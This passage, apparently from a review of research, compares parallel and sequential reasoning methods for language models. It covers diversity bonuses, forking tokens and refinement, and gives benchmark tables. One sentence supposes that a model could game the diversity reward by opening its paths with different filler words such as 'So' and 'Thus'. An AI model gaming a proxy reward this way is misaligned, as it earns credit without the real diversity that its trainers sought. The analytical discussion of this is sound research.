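Qian and colleagues attribute the convergence of parallel paths to the reward, which depends only on the final answer. All the paths come from the same model, so when reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the most reliable pattern, every path becomes more likely to follow it.

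However, using different methods can indirectly increase reward. Suppose factoring fails on 10% of problems and the formula fails on a different 20%. Two factoring paths succeed on 90% of problems, while one path of each kind could succeed on all of them if the model always recognised the right answer when merging. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not show that collapse is inevitable. Their similarity scores also come from a single point in training, so the scores don't show that the reward caused the similarity.

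Their remedy, Diverse Parallel Thinking, adds a bonus for paths that begin differently:

$$R = r_{\text{correct}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{diversity}}$$

The diversity term is the share of pairs of paths whose first n tokens differ. The main experiments used two paths and set n to 1, so the model received the bonus whenever the two first tokens differed. The format and diversity terms applied in only two of every ten training steps, to keep training focused on correct answers.

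A model could get this bonus by starting one path with "So" and the other with "Thus". Qian and colleagues accept that different openings can lead to the same strategy, and they treat the measure as an easily computed proxy. In their tests, though, the paths came to share fewer words overall, and GPT-5-mini also rated them as less similar.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average of seven mathematics scores | Pass@256 on AIME 2025 |
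|---|---|---|
| GRPO without parallel paths | 48.6% | 56.0% |
| Parallel-R1 | 49.3% | 50.9% |
| Diverse Parallel Thinking | 51.3% | 57.0% |

The bonus recovered the coverage that Parallel-R1 had lost at 256 samples, but this was only one point above ordinary reinforcement learning. The average gain of two points over Parallel-R1 may be slightly inflated, because Qian and colleagues chose the best of seven versions of the bonus using the same benchmarks. The other six versions averaged between 49.5% and 51.2%.

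Increasing the number of paths from two to four lowered single-attempt accuracy on all three benchmarks tested.

### Teaching each start token a different way of reasoning

*Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes set supervised fine-tuning, a method meant to make parallel traces differ from the first token.

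ParaThinker's training assigns control tokens to solutions at random, so each token learns from every kind of solution. Jia and colleagues instead let the model's own predictions decide the pairing. They used six start tokens, which they call global forking tokens, and four solutions per question from a pool written by several other models. For each combination, they calculated the loss L, the average surprise per token of solution j when it follows start token i. They then chose the pairing σ with the lowest total loss, with no token used twice:

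$$\hat\sigma=\arg\min_\sigma\sum_j L_{\sigma(j),\,j}$$

Suppose there are two tokens and two solutions, with these losses:

| | Factoring | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Token 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Pairing token 1 with factoring and token 2 with the formula gives a total loss of 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1. The opposite pairing gives a lower total, 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8, so the model trains on that one. Training lowers those two losses further, which makes the same pairing more likely next time. A small initial difference can grow this way until each token specialises in one method.

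The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions and tested it on AIME 2025:

| Training on the same solutions | One attempt | Vote over 6 | Vote over 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.0% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Random pairing | 55.1% | 67.6% | 80.0% |
| Lowest-loss pairing | 58.1% | 73.9% | 86.7% |

After random pairing, accuracy was about 55% whichever token started the trace, and trace lengths did not differ consistently between tokens. After lowest-loss pairing, trace lengths clearly differed between tokens, and two of the six tokens were less accurate than the others. This makes it doubtful that ParaThinker's randomly assigned tokens add much variety.

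Traces of different lengths may still use the same strategy. When Jia and colleagues used the same four sources for every question, one token became tied to DeepSeek-R1's solutions and another to Gemini's. A token may therefore trigger one source's writing habits. They give examples where the tokens lead to different mathematical approaches, but they did not count strategies across many problems.

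The researchers also added a short reinforcement learning stage that trains only the choice of start token. Their summary, *Diverse reasoning traces teach LLMs to make better decisions*, reports that the full method beat ordinary fine-tuning followed by GRPO by 5.4 points on AIME 2024 and 6.8 points on AIME 2025.

### Refining one line of reasoning instead

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that parallel sampling takes a lot of compute on problems that a model rarely solves. If one trace in 1,000 is correct, it takes 2,995 traces to have a 95% chance of finding a correct one, and voting would probably still select a wrong answer. Revising a single answer could do better if each revision raises the chance of success.

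Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, compared parallel and sequential reasoning in five open models. In the parallel condition, a model wrote three, six or nine independent traces and took a vote among their answers. In the sequential condition, it wrote the same number of traces one after another, each time checking the earlier ones for errors. Each trace could use up to 4,096 tokens.

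Refinement scored higher than parallel attempts in 43 of 45 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential attempts and 30.0% with six parallel ones. AIME is a small test and the results come from one random seed, but chance can't explain such a consistent lead across the comparisons.

The token limit might explain much of sequential refinement's lead over parallel traces. A parallel trace that runs out of tokens before reaching an answer contributes nothing, whereas a sequential one can finish in the next attempt. Consistent with this, refinement led by an average of about 19 points on AIME, where solutions tend to be long, and by 4.5 on GPQA-Diamond. ParaThinker's eight short paths failed in a similar way.

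But refinement can also outperform parallel sampling when attempts are long. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a 36-billion-parameter model on 456 hard programming problems, with attempts that averaged about 60,000 tokens. At a total of 160,000 tokens, refinement solved about 49% of the problems and parallel sampling about 45%. Zhang, Guo and colleagues had trained the model to check and revise its own programs, which favours refinement.

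Refinement levelled off at about 55% after 500,000 tokens. Running 16 refined lines in parallel raised this to about 61% but used 7.6 million tokens per problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra gain to different lines exploring different strategies, but they did not count the strategies.

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three parallel attempts at a mathematics problem, from which the model chose one, with a single attempt followed by a critique and revision. Each attempt could use up to 131,072 tokens. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 of 60 problems with parallel attempts, 48 with revision and 46 with neither. Qwen3-Next solved 30 with each method and 31 with neither. The two methods had the same maximum budget, but DeepSeek used nearly twice as much of it for parallel attempts as for revision.

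| Comparison | Tokens per attempt | The single line of reasoning | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Chopra | Up to 4,096 | Reviews its work several times | Refinement |
| Wen and colleagues | Up to 16K in parallel | Continues until the model stops | Parallel |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 60,000 on average | Revises after checking itself | Refinement at first, then both together |
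| Yang and colleagues | Up to 131,072 | Gets one critique and revision | Parallel for one of two models |

Parallel traces work best when each has enough tokens to finish and the alternative is a single trace that stops on its own or gets little feedback. Refinement works best when attempts are short or the model has learned to find its own mistakes.

The final score also depends on how an answer is chosen, so it can be low even when the search has found a correct one. In the same study, Yang and colleagues collected sets of three programs from five models. Of 500 sets, 457 contained a correct program. When the model chose, it submitted a correct program for only 376 sets, partly because it often failed to return a usable choice. Choosing the program that passed the most public test examples raised the number to 453.

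Sharma and Chopra also compared variety directly by having gpt-oss-120b write jokes in parallel and sequentially. The jokes written in parallel differed more in meaning, while those written sequentially used a more varied vocabulary. If mathematical solutions behave the same way, sequential refinement can be more accurate while exploring fewer ideas.
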